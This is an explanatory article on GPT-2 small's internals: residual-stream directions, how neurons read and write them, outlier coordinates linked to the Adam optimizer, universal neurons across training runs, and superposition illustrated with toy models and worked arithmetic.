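# Residual-stream directions in GPT-2 small and how they relate to individual neurons

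## GPT-2 small, its residual stream and its neurons

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the smallest in a family of four. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how such a model arrives at its probabilities, and they have to choose the units in which to describe it. One option is the neuron, a unit built into the architecture, and GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons. The other is the direction, a fixed pattern in the 768 numbers that pass from each layer of the model to the next. Since late 2023, researchers have published hundreds of thousands of directions for GPT-2 small.

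Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced the GPT-2 family in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The smallest model has 12 layers and a width of 768. Its vocabulary holds 50,257 tokens (words or fragments of words), and it can take in 1,024 of them at a time. The training text came from slightly over 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, about 40 GB in total, and excluded Wikipedia.

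Sources give different parameter counts for GPT-2 small. The GPT-2 paper gives 117 million, which OpenAI later called an error, and recent papers give 124 million. TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of research, lists 85 million on its reference page, *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*. The difference between the last two figures, 39 million, is about the size of the lookup tables for tokens and positions, so the library's figure seems to cover only the layers.

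### One token through one layer

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small finds the right name, "Mary", to continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Each token in the sentence has its own *residual stream*, which starts as the sum of two vectors of 768 numbers. The model looks up one vector for the token and the other for its position.

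Layer 9 (the tenth, since the layers are numbered 0 to 11) first applies attention at the last token, "to". Twelve attention heads work in parallel. Each takes a weighted mix of information from this token and the ones before it and turns it into a vector of 768 numbers. Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens. Two of the heads in layer 9 belong to a group of three that Wang and colleagues call name movers. On average, name movers put a weight of 0.59 on the correct name, and they copy it to the final position. The layer sums the twelve vectors and adds the result to the stream at "to".

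The second half of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles each token on its own. It multiplies the 768 numbers by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers and puts each of these through an activation function called GELU, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and squeezes large negative ones to nearly zero. The 3,072 results are the activations of the layer's *neurons*. A second matrix turns them back into 768 numbers, and the layer adds those to the stream too. With x for the stream, a for attention's output and m for the MLP's output, the whole layer comes to two additions:

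x(after attention) = x(before the layer) + a

x(after the layer) = x(after attention) + m

Layers only add to the stream, so at any point it is the sum of everything added so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). By the end of GPT-2 small, it is the sum of 26 vectors: two from the lookup tables, twelve from attention and twelve from the MLPs. A contribution stays in the sum until a later layer adds something that cancels it. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) likens the stream to "working memory", which is a fair comparison, though the stream does no computing itself. Researchers say that layers "read from" the stream and "write to" it, and both phrases are shorthand for multiplying by a matrix.

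Before each layer reads the stream, a step called LayerNorm takes a copy, subtracts the average of its 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Doubling every number in the stream would therefore make almost no difference to the layer that reads it. The proportions between the numbers carry the information, which is one reason to think in terms of directions.

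After layer 11, the model applies a final LayerNorm to the stream and takes the dot product of the result with each of 50,257 vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. These dot products, called logits, determine the probabilities. Wang and colleagues found that "Mary"-type answers had a higher logit than "John"-type answers in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, and that the difference averaged 3.56 over all 100,000.

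### Directions and features

A *direction* is a vector of length 1. In two dimensions, (0.6, 0.8) is a direction because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The *projection* of an activation onto a direction is their dot product, which measures how much of the direction the activation contains. The projection of (5, 10) onto (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. The *cosine similarity* of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it doesn't depend on their lengths. It ranges from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (pointing the same way). The cosine similarity of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6.

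Some directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream have a known meaning. One is the output vector for "Mary" minus the output vector for "John", scaled to length 1. The projection of the final, normalised stream onto this direction measures how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John", up to a constant and a scale factor. The projection can be negative, and it often receives negative contributions. For example, Wang and colleagues found two attention heads, in layers 10 and 11, that lower the correct name's score.

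A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is about law". Many papers also use the word for the direction itself, which blurs a useful distinction. Any vector of 768 numbers with length 1 is a direction, but saying that it represents a feature is a claim about the model, and that claim can be wrong. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 sentences of the Mary-and-John kind and looked at 24,576 published directions in layer 8. One was automatically labeled "cryptographic keys", but it was essentially inactive except in the 45 sentences where one person handed the other "the keys". Either the label is too narrow or the direction has more to do with the word "keys" than with encryption.

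A neuron or direction is *monosemantic* if it responds to one thing and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a study of the neurons in layer 11, describes neuron 737 as a detector of paragraph boundaries, which would make it monosemantic. A neuron that responded to both legal prose and cake recipes would clearly be polysemantic. Many cases are less clear, such as neuron 2600, also in layer 11, which fires on currencies, dates and names. These count as one thing if the reader accepts Balogh's heading for them, "referential concreteness", and as three otherwise. Balogh named 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons and classed the rest as not individually legible.

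### How similar two random directions are

Later comparisons in this field lean heavily on cosines, and a cosine means little without knowing what chance would produce. In 768 dimensions chance produces very small ones. To see why, turn the axes so that the first direction lies exactly along axis number one. Its cosine with a second, random direction is then just the second direction's first coordinate. The squares of that direction's 768 coordinates add up to 1, and chance favours no axis over another, so each square averages 1/768. The typical size of a coordinate, and so of the cosine, is

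1/√768 ≈ 0.036.

About 95% of random pairs of directions have a cosine between −0.07 and 0.07, and only about three in a thousand fall outside ±0.11. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore eight times the chance level here, though a correlation of that size may seem weak in social science.

The baseline for chance similarity needs adjusting in two situations. The first is a search through a long list for the best match, where a high cosine is more likely by chance. The closest of 24,576 random directions to any given one would have a cosine of roughly 0.15. The second arises because activations are not spread evenly over the space. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, note that a few dimensions and a few tokens in models of this type have very large values, so two vectors can look similar merely because they share a large component.

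In Balogh's analysis, a layer 11 neuron qualified for one group only if its output direction had a cosine above 0.4 with the MLP's average output at certain tokens. That threshold is eleven times the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions in 768 dimensions, which is about 0.036. It is weaker evidence of alignment than this suggests, because the neuron also had to fire on more than 75% of tokens and so contributes to the average it is compared with. Seven neurons qualified. Balogh reports cosines of 0.52 to 0.73 among six of them, and about 0.0 between the seventh, neuron 2600, and the others. Random directions would almost never have cosines as high as those among the six, but they nearly always have cosines close to 0, as neuron 2600 does with the others.

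### Where researchers record activations

A published direction belongs to one particular place in the model. TransformerLens lets researchers copy out or change the numbers at each of these places, and most papers on GPT-2 small use its names for them. Within one layer they come in this order:

| Name in TransformerLens | What it holds | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|
| hook_resid_pre | the stream before the layer | 768 |
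| hook_attn_out | attention's output | 768 |
| hook_resid_mid | the stream after attention | 768 |
| mlp.hook_pre | the neurons before the activation function | 3,072 |
| mlp.hook_post | the neuron activations | 3,072 |
| hook_mlp_out | the MLP's output | 768 |
| hook_resid_post | the stream after the MLP | 768 |

The stream after one layer is the stream before the next, so "layer 7, post" and "layer 8, pre" refer to the same values. Layer numbers alone can therefore mislead. The layer 7 and layer 8 results for GPT-2 small in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) come from the input to layer 7 and the output of layer 8, which are two full layers apart. Newer code renames the input and output sites hook_in and hook_out, according to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*. Liu and Han warn that the Hugging Face software library returns the last layer's stream only after the final LayerNorm, so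 they recorded that layer's raw output instead.

The neuron activations in an MLP layer form a vector with 3,072 dimensions, one for each neuron. A single neuron is therefore a direction in that space, with a 1 in one place and zeros in the other 3,071. The residual stream and the MLP's output have 768 dimensions. Cosine similarity is not defined between vectors of different lengths, so comparing a neuron with a residual-stream direction requires using the neuron's 768 input weights or 768 output weights. The MLP's output is also not enough to determine which neurons produced it, because many different sets of 3,072 activations give the same 768 numbers.

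### Why a model from 2019, and neurons or directions

GPT-2 small is a very weak model by 2026 standards. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, searched it for parts that respond to storytelling, but left it out of their tests of generated text because it could not reliably write coherently. Findings about its internals may not apply to models that write coherently.

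Researchers keep using GPT-2 small because it takes little compute, is openly available and has already been studied in detail. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi recorded all their activations on a laptop in about ten minutes. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page, a public browser for the model's parts, offers several sets of directions from different groups. Its latest additions, which include a catalogue of the MLP neurons, date from November 2026. Researchers can therefore compare new sets of directions with earlier ones. *Shaped SAEs*, for example, matches its directions in number and sparsity to two older public sets. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) similarly uses the Mary-and-John task and two other tasks on GPT-2 small to test methods intended to find the mechanism behind a behaviour. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), which examines what a finite number of experiments can prove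 about how a network computes, also includes results for the model.

Despite all this study, the MLPs remain harder to understand than the attention heads. Wang and colleagues explained the naming task entirely in terms of attention heads. But when they knocked out every MLP after the first, the right name went from scoring 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average to scoring 1.1 lower. The neurons in those MLPs therefore matter to the task in some way that an explanation based on heads leaves out.

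An analyst can describe the model by its neurons or by directions in its residual stream. Neurons are easier to identify because their number is fixed, the activation function acts on each one separately, and nobody has to train anything to find them. The residual stream has no such ready-made parts. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no special reason to expect its 768 coordinates to be meaningful, and the analyst needs some other method to choose among unlimited possible directions. One common method trains a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns a long list of directions from recorded activations, but a different method or a second training run may produce a different list. Directions are worth using despite this drawback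 if people can explain them better than neurons, and if changing a direction changes what the model does in the way its explanation predicts.

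## How a neuron reads and writes residual-stream directions

A neuron in GPT-2 small consists of two lists of 768 numbers and one extra number. The *input weights* determine which patterns in the residual stream make the neuron active, and the *output weights* determine what it then adds to the stream. The extra number, the bias, raises or lowers the threshold. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the formula for a whole MLP layer, and for one neuron it comes to

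activation = GELU(input weights · normalised stream + bias)

vector added to the stream = activation × output weights

The MLP's output is the sum of 3,072 such vectors and an output bias that is the same for every token. A neuron's input weights and output weights each have 768 entries, so scaling either set to length 1 gives a direction in the stream. Each neuron therefore has two directions, one that it reads and one that it writes.

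### Reading

The model applies LayerNorm to the residual stream before a neuron reads it, and part of LayerNorm can be moved into the neuron's weights. Gurnee and colleagues do this with a standard step called folding, in which they multiply LayerNorm's learned scale into the input weights and add the effect of its learned shift to the bias. Folding does not change what the model computes, and the folded input weights are the ones to compare with directions in the stream.

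What remains of LayerNorm is subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which always leaves a vector of length √768, or about 27.7. The number that goes into GELU is therefore

27.7 × length of the input weights × cosine + bias,

where the cosine is between the input weights and the stream with its mean subtracted. GELU multiplies a number z by the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Take an invented neuron with input weights of length 1 and a bias of −1.5. At a cosine of 0.1, GELU receives 2.77 − 1.5 = 1.27 and returns 1.14. At a cosine of 0 it receives −1.5 and returns −0.10. GELU never returns less than about −0.17, so a neuron can add a large positive multiple of its output weights but only a very small negative one.

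Published activations depend slightly on which version of GELU the code uses. OpenAI found in August 2023 that it had used a faster variant for its GPT-2 neuron data, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability*, a copy of the company's documentation. For GPT-2 small, the median error was 0.009, and one activation in a thousand was off by more than 0.17.

GPT-2 small uses the same table of token vectors at its input and output, so an analyst can look up which words a neuron's input and output directions most resemble. In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick did this for every neuron in the model. The input weights of neuron 2361 in layer 10 resemble "baseball" and its output weights resemble "player". For neuron 1259 in layer 0, the corresponding words are "pop" and "balloon". Many input weights matched groups of related words, especially in layer 0, but far fewer output weights matched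 anything readable. The unreadable outputs may still be meaningful, because a later layer can use a direction that resembles no word.

A neuron's two directions can also be nearly opposite. Gurnee and colleagues found cosines between input and output weights ranging from about −0.8 to 0.8. Nearly all the neurons that were active on most tokens had cosines near −0.8, and most of them were in the first quarter of the layers. A neuron with such a negative cosine weakens the pattern that activates it. The paper lists the finding among its unexplained results.

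### Writing to a chosen direction

To find how much a neuron adds to some direction d, take the dot product of d with the vector that the neuron adds:

contribution to d = activation × (output weights · d)

Since d has length 1, this is also the activation times the length of the output weights times their cosine with d. A neuron with an activation of 3, output weights of length 1.2 and a cosine of 0.25 adds 3 × 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.9 to the stream's projection onto d. A negative cosine would lower the projection instead.

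The amount of d that the MLP writes is exactly the sum of the contributions from all 3,072 neurons and the output bias. This total can be large even if no single neuron is closely aligned with d. Suppose 30 neurons each have an activation of 1, output weights of length 1.2 and a cosine of 0.1 with d. Each contributes 0.12, so together they contribute 3.6, four times as much as the neuron in the first example. A search for well-aligned neurons would probably miss them, since about 17 of the layer's 3,072 neurons would have a cosine beyond ±0.1 with d by chance alone, so finding them requires looking at the activations as well as the weights.

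Similarly, one neuron writes to many directions at once. Its output weights are exactly perpendicular to very few directions, so it changes almost every projection at least slightly. If the directions are perpendicular to one another, their squared cosines with the output weights can't add up to more than 1. Sixteen such directions could each have a cosine of 0.25 (16 × 0.0625 = 1), and the neuron in the first example would then add 0.9 to the projection onto each. Even more directions could have this cosine if they weren't all perpendicular to one another.

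These sums give exactly what the neuron adds to the stream, but they don't determine its effect on the rest of the model. Later layers may cancel the contribution, and they receive it only after LayerNorm has divided by the stream's standard deviation. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* documents that the stream gets much longer from layer to layer in GPT-2 XL, the largest model of the family, and mentions an earlier observation of the same growth in GPT-2 small. If the standard deviation is 2 where one layer reads the stream and 6 where a later layer does, the contribution of 0.9 is normalised to 0.45 at the first layer and 0.15 at the later one.

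### From neuron space to the stream

Some researchers look for directions among the 3,072 neuron activations instead of in the stream. Such a direction assigns a number to each neuron, and the output matrix turns it into a vector in the stream by adding up the neurons' output weights in those proportions. A direction with 0.8 on neuron A and 0.6 on neuron B writes

0.8 × (A's output weights) + 0.6 × (B's output weights).

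A direction with 1 on a single neuron just gives that neuron's output weights.

The mapping does not preserve angles. Any two neurons are perpendicular in neuron space by construction, but their output weights may point in similar directions, as they do for Balogh's six neurons in layer 11. Because the mapping goes from 3,072 dimensions to 768, at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron space write nothing to the stream.

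Given a stream direction d, one can compute output weights · d for every neuron in a layer. These 3,072 numbers show which neurons would write d if they were active, but not which neurons are active.

### Connections through the stream

A neuron in layer 2 and a neuron in layer 9 have no weight that joins them directly. They interact through the stream, and OpenAI defined the strength of this indirect connection when it released its neuron data. With g for the 768 learned scales of the LayerNorm in front of the later neuron's MLP, and × for multiplying coordinate by coordinate, the definitions are:

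neuron to later neuron = output weights · (g × input weights)

token to neuron = token vector · (g × input weights)

neuron to token = output weights · (g of the final LayerNorm × token vector)

In a three-dimensional stream, output weights (1, 0, 2), scales (1, 1, 0.5) and input weights (0.5, 3, 1) give a connection of 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5. If the earlier neuron has an activation of 3 and the stream's standard deviation is 6, the earlier neuron raises the later neuron's input by roughly 3 × 1.5 / 6 = 0.75. Replacing the output weights with any direction d gives the effect of d on a later neuron, so the same formula links published directions to the neurons that read them.

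GPT-2 small has about 620 million pairs of neurons in different layers, and almost every pair has a nonzero connection. The formulas leave out the division by the standard deviation, the biases, the effects of the layers in between, and GELU. A strong connection may therefore never matter, for example because the two neurons are never active on the same text. GELU is the most serious omission when following a direction through several layers, because the effect of a change in a neuron's input depends on how active the neuron already is. Transcoders, which replace an MLP with a sparser network, are one attempt to address this problem.

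### Why neurons have natural axes and the stream does not

Rotating the whole stream doesn't change the model's behaviour if the weights that read and write it rotate too. A dot product stays the same when both its vectors rotate together, so each neuron receives the same input as before. Researchers therefore say the stream has no *privileged basis*, meaning no set of axes that the architecture treats differently from others.

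Rotating the inputs to the neurons and undoing the rotation after GELU changes the result, because GELU acts on each neuron separately. Take two neurons with inputs 2 and −2. GELU turns them into 1.95 and −0.05. If we first rotate the pair of inputs clockwise by 45 degrees, they become 0 and −2.83. Applying GELU and rotating back then gives about 0.005 and −0.005 instead of 1.95 and −0.05. Reordering the neurons is the exception, since it doesn't change what the network computes. The neurons are therefore a privileged basis, which makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

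LayerNorm is a small exception to the rotation argument. Even with its learned scales folded into the weights, subtracting the mean still singles out one direction in the stream, the one in which all 768 numbers are equal. The next LayerNorm removes anything a neuron writes along that direction, so Gurnee and colleagues remove this component from the output weights before computing cosines.

### Coordinates that stand out anyway

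Three of the 768 coordinates in GPT-2 small's residual stream dominate the cosine similarity between stream vectors, which we wouldn't expect if the coordinates were arbitrary. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, ran the model on random Wikipedia articles and computed the cosine between the two tokens' stream vectors for 500,000 random pairs. A cosine is a sum of 768 terms, one per coordinate, so they could measure each coordinate's share. If all coordinates contributed equally, any three would contribute about 0.4% of the total.

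| Layers completed | Average cosine | Share from the top three coordinates | Variance in cosines explained after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 16% | 99.6% |
| 6 | 0.49 | 74% | 68% |
| 11 | 0.64 | 81% | 35% |
| 12 | 0.89 | 97% | 23% |

The last column compares cosines computed with and without the three coordinates. After eleven layers, these coordinates largely determine which pairs of tokens look similar. The last row probably describes the stream after the final LayerNorm, since the data came from the Hugging Face library. Much of the variation in the large values follows position and punctuation, and the first token of a text and the full stop stand out. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before comparing activations, which brought the model's similarities closer to human ratings of word pairs. Interpreting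 a neuron's input weights requires the same care, because a small weight on one of these coordinates can have a large effect.

It is less clear whether the model needs the large coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero at the final layer and saw only vanishingly small changes in GPT-2's predictions. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, reports that zeroing such coordinates has a large effect on how well a model predicts text. The results may differ because of where the coordinates were zeroed. Timkey and van Schijndel removed them through LayerNorm's scale and shift, after the division by the standard deviation. Zeroing a very large coordinate in the stream itself would also shrink the standard deviation, which would enlarge all the other coordinates for the layers that read them.

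It is harder to explain why the large values sit on single coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied this in a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. They measured *kurtosis*, which reflects how often a set of numbers contains extreme values and is 3 for a bell curve. A feature along a random direction, or a sum of such features, spreads over all the coordinates in roughly a bell curve, but the model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3. When the researchers rotated the activations at random, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values were tied to the original axes.

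The researchers then tested possible causes. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike left the extreme values in place or made them slightly worse. They also considered limited numerical precision, because computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, but rotating the finished model's weights barely changed its loss. They also trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers. It learned just as well, and the extreme values appeared in the coordinates the layers used for computing, while the stream itself had a kurtosis of about 3.

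By elimination, this pointed to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the weights during training. Adam scales each weight's step using separate statistics for that weight, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), plain gradient descent steps in proportion to (3, 4), but Adam's first step is in proportion to (1, 1). In rotated axes, the same gradient could be (5, 0), and Adam's first step would then be exactly along it. Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that Adam was responsible.

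In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus tested Adam's effect directly by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice. Kurtosis ended more than 100 above the bell-curve value with Adam, but stayed at about that value throughout training with gradient descent and momentum. They used such a small model because gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) keeps Adam but has it compute its statistics in rotated axes, which effectively removed the extreme values. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) confirms the mechanism in a simpler setting, where rotating the axes changed the matrix that Adam learned by about a third of its size and left the result of gradient descent unchanged.

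That is good evidence that Adam can cause the effect, though none of it comes from retraining GPT-2 small. Other causes may contribute. *Finding the uncertainty vector in GPT2 scale transformers* examines a model of similar size and traces unusual behaviour in one coordinate to a small variation in the model's starting weights. Whatever the cause, a few large coordinates tied to position and punctuation do not show that all 768 coordinates are interpretable.

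### Neurons that recur across training runs

If the neuron axes matter, separately trained models might end up with some of the same neurons. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on five Stanford replicas of GPT-2 small that differ only in their random seed, not on OpenAI's own weights. They compared the neurons' activations on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. Comparing the neurons' weights across models would have been meaningless because, by the rotation argument, each model can have its own coordinates for the stream.

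For each neuron in the first model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the activations within each layer of the other models, which destroys the neuron axes but keeps the information. They called a neuron *universal* if its average correlation exceeded its baseline by more than 0.5. In the GPT-2 small replica, 4.16% of neurons qualified, or about 1,530 of 36,864.

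The threshold is arbitrary, as the paper notes, and the share varies between models. It was 1.23% in GPT-2 medium. A possible explanation in the paper is that larger models have fewer universal neurons, but size alone can't explain why the share was also only 1.26% in Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small. Pythia differs in its training text, its handling of positions and its lack of dropout (randomly switching off values during training), and any of these might matter.

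The universal neurons were usually interpretable. Some respond to one word, to the previous token or to a topic. Gurnee and colleagues also examined what neurons write, mostly in GPT-2 medium, by taking the dot product of each neuron's output weights with every token's output vector. *Prediction neurons* raise the scores of a related group of tokens and have little effect on most others. One raises the scores of numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. *Suppression neurons* lower the scores of such a group, for example tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. *Partition neurons* split the vocabulary in two. One raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest. Prediction neurons become more common after the middle of the model, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the last layers. This pattern held in all five GPT-2 medium replicas and was largely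 the same in five Pythia models.

Suppression neurons were most active when the actual next token belonged to the group they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model combines many imperfect neurons, some promoting and some suppressing the same tokens, to reach a better-calibrated estimate. If so, many neurons jointly write one direction, some adding to it and others subtracting from it.

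A neuron can also change the prediction without favouring any particular token. Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has very large weights but almost no direct effect on any token's score. When researchers artificially increased its activation, the stream's standard deviation rose, the final LayerNorm divided everything by a larger number, and the model became less certain. In the GPT-2 small replica, they found an even clearer pair of such neurons, one that raises uncertainty and one that lowers it. These neurons would look nearly irrelevant under OpenAI's neuron-to-token formula because it leaves out the LayerNorm division.

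Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the five GPT-2 small replicas through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through to 5.71% at three quarters. At that later point, a threshold of 0.4 would have given 11.33%, and a threshold of 0.6 would have given 2.41%. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. Setting all the universal neurons to zero disrupted predictions far more than setting all the others to zero, even though the others make up about 95% of the total. Part of this difference may come from layer 0, where removing the universal neurons did by far the most damage, and part from the large weights that Gurnee and colleagues found in universal neurons generally.

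Universal neurons are usually off and occasionally very active, as a detector for a single thing would be. Gurnee and colleagues found that in non-universal neurons, the inputs to GELU usually follow something close to a bell curve, with no heavy tail. A neuron that adds up many unrelated signals would produce such a curve.

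## Why one neuron can respond to several unrelated things

Many kinds of neural network contain neurons that respond to unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an image classifier in which one neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall birds and combination locks. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), researchers discussed the possibility of such neurons as early as 1981, and neuroscientists usually call this mixed selectivity.

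It is harder to say how common such neurons are in GPT-2. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the 30% most active neurons for different classes of text and found an overlap of more than 60% between positive and negative film reviews. The paper takes this as a high degree of polysemanticity, which is too strong a conclusion because two random selections of 30% would already overlap by about 30%, and a monosemantic neuron that responds to film reviews in general would belong to both groups.

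### Features as directions

Most explanations of polysemantic neurons start from the *linear representation hypothesis*, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, divide into two claims. One is that an activation breaks down into features that people can understand one at a time. The other is that each feature has its own direction, and that the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

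activation ≈ strength 1 × direction 1 + strength 2 × direction 2 + …

The activation for a text that is strongly about law and slightly formal might contain 2 times the "law" direction and 0.5 times the "formal" direction. Working out that a text is about law can take many nonlinear steps, but the linear representation hypothesis only requires the result to appear in the activation as an amount of a direction.

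There are good reasons to expect features to be directions. A neuron computes a dot product with its input, so it can detect a feature in one step if the feature is a direction. Word vectors also fit this hypothesis to some extent. For example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The hypothesis may still fail for some features, such as those that seem to form a circle.

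Under the hypothesis, a monosemantic neuron is the special case in which a feature's direction lies along the neuron's axis. What counts as a feature is less clear. Elhage and colleagues use a working definition in which a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. They admit that this is slightly circular, and nobody can apply it to GPT-2 small by inspecting that model alone.

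### More features than dimensions

A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. *Superposition* means using these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than there are dimensions.

Because there are more directions than dimensions, the directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a formula for the smallest total overlap a set of directions can have. By this formula, the typical cosine for 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions is at least 0.0355. Random directions come close to this minimum, at 0.0361.

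Small overlaps add up when many features are active. Suppose 20 features with random directions are present at strength 1, and we project the activation onto the direction of an absent feature. The result should be 0, but it will typically be off by √20 × 0.036, or 0.16. With 400 features present, the typical error would be 0.72, making it hard to tell an absent feature from a present one. This error is called *interference*. Superposition therefore works best when features are *sparse*, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

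Some of the weights connecting neurons in different layers may also be mere side effects of superposition. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider these side effects a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, rather than on one particular input.

### An example in two dimensions

Take a space with two dimensions and three features:

A = (0.87, 0.5), B = (−0.87, 0.5), C = (0, −1)

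Each direction has length 1, apart from rounding, and forms an angle of 120 degrees with each of the other two, so the cosine between any two is −0.5.

A neuron that reads the second coordinate gets 0.5 when A is present and 0.5 when B is present. It is polysemantic, and we can't tell from its activation which of the two is there. Projecting onto the direction of A distinguishes them, giving 1 when A is present and −0.5 when B is. A ReLU, a simpler relative of GELU that replaces negative numbers with 0, then removes the −0.5. This decoder recovers all three features perfectly from two numbers, as long as only one is present at a time.

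| Features present | Activation | Projections onto A, B and C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.87, 0.5) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.87, 0.5) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0, 1) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A and B occur together, each projects negatively onto the other, which halves both readings. A more sophisticated decoder could correct this, but only with an assumption about the input, because A and B at strength 2 with C at strength 1 also give (0, 1). When all three are present at equal strength, they cancel out, and as Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder can distinguish that case from an input with no features.

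How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If three features are each present independently in 5% of inputs, about 5% of the inputs that contain at least one feature contain more than one. If each is present in half of inputs, the figure is 57%.

### The toy-model experiment

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a network would arrive at such an arrangement through training. They invented data in which each input is a list of feature values. Each value is 0 with a chosen probability, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network compresses the list x into a shorter vector h and then tries to restore it:

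h = W x

restored x = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. The network uses the same directions to write the features and to read them back, and b is a bias for each feature. Training reduces the squared error, with a larger penalty for mistakes on features that the researchers had designated as more important. With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity:

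| How often each feature is 0 | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, at right angles; the other three are missing |
| 80% of the time | The four most important features, as two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% of the time | All five features, arranged as a pentagon |

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so a feature produces a small positive reading for its neighbours, which the ReLU alone does not remove. The network learned slightly negative biases that remove some of this noise. These biases also lower the feature's own reading, and the network learned longer feature vectors to compensate.

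The ReLU is essential. In a larger version with 20 features and five dimensions, a network without it always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The network with the ReLU did the same when the features were never 0, but kept more features as sparsity increased.

Storing two features in one number can produce less error than storing only one of them, if both are rare enough. Shi and colleagues store two features, each present with probability p, in a single number, the first as 1 and the second as −1. A ReLU decoder makes mistakes only when both are present, so its expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing that the other is absent gives an error of p. Sharing is therefore better for any p below one half, and at p = 0.05 it reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. The best linear decoder for the shared number leaves half of each feature's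 variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

The networks also switched abruptly between leaving a feature out, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues found that the networks tended to place features that often occur together at right angles, and features that rarely occur together in opposite directions.

None of these networks has neurons in the sense that GPT-2 small does, because nothing in them favours the axes of h. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to h. With ten features and five neurons, neurons represented single features when sparsity was low and several when it was high, and at some sparsity levels the same network contained both kinds of neuron. They trained 1,000 networks at each level and displayed the best, so the results describe good solutions more reliably than typical ones.

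In another experiment, networks with 40 neurons learned to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were sparse, the networks did this even though many neurons handled several features at once. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would almost all come from its main feature, so someone who looked only at those would wrongly call it monosemantic.

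### How far the result carries over to language models

The experiment shows that networks can learn superposition and that sparse features encourage it, but not that this is why GPT-2 small's neurons are polysemantic. The researchers chose the features in advance and mostly made them independent of one another. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that independence between features allows one to call a neuron polysemantic with confidence. Features in language aren't guaranteed to be independent, so a neuron that responds to both "court" and "contract" may combine two features or represent one.

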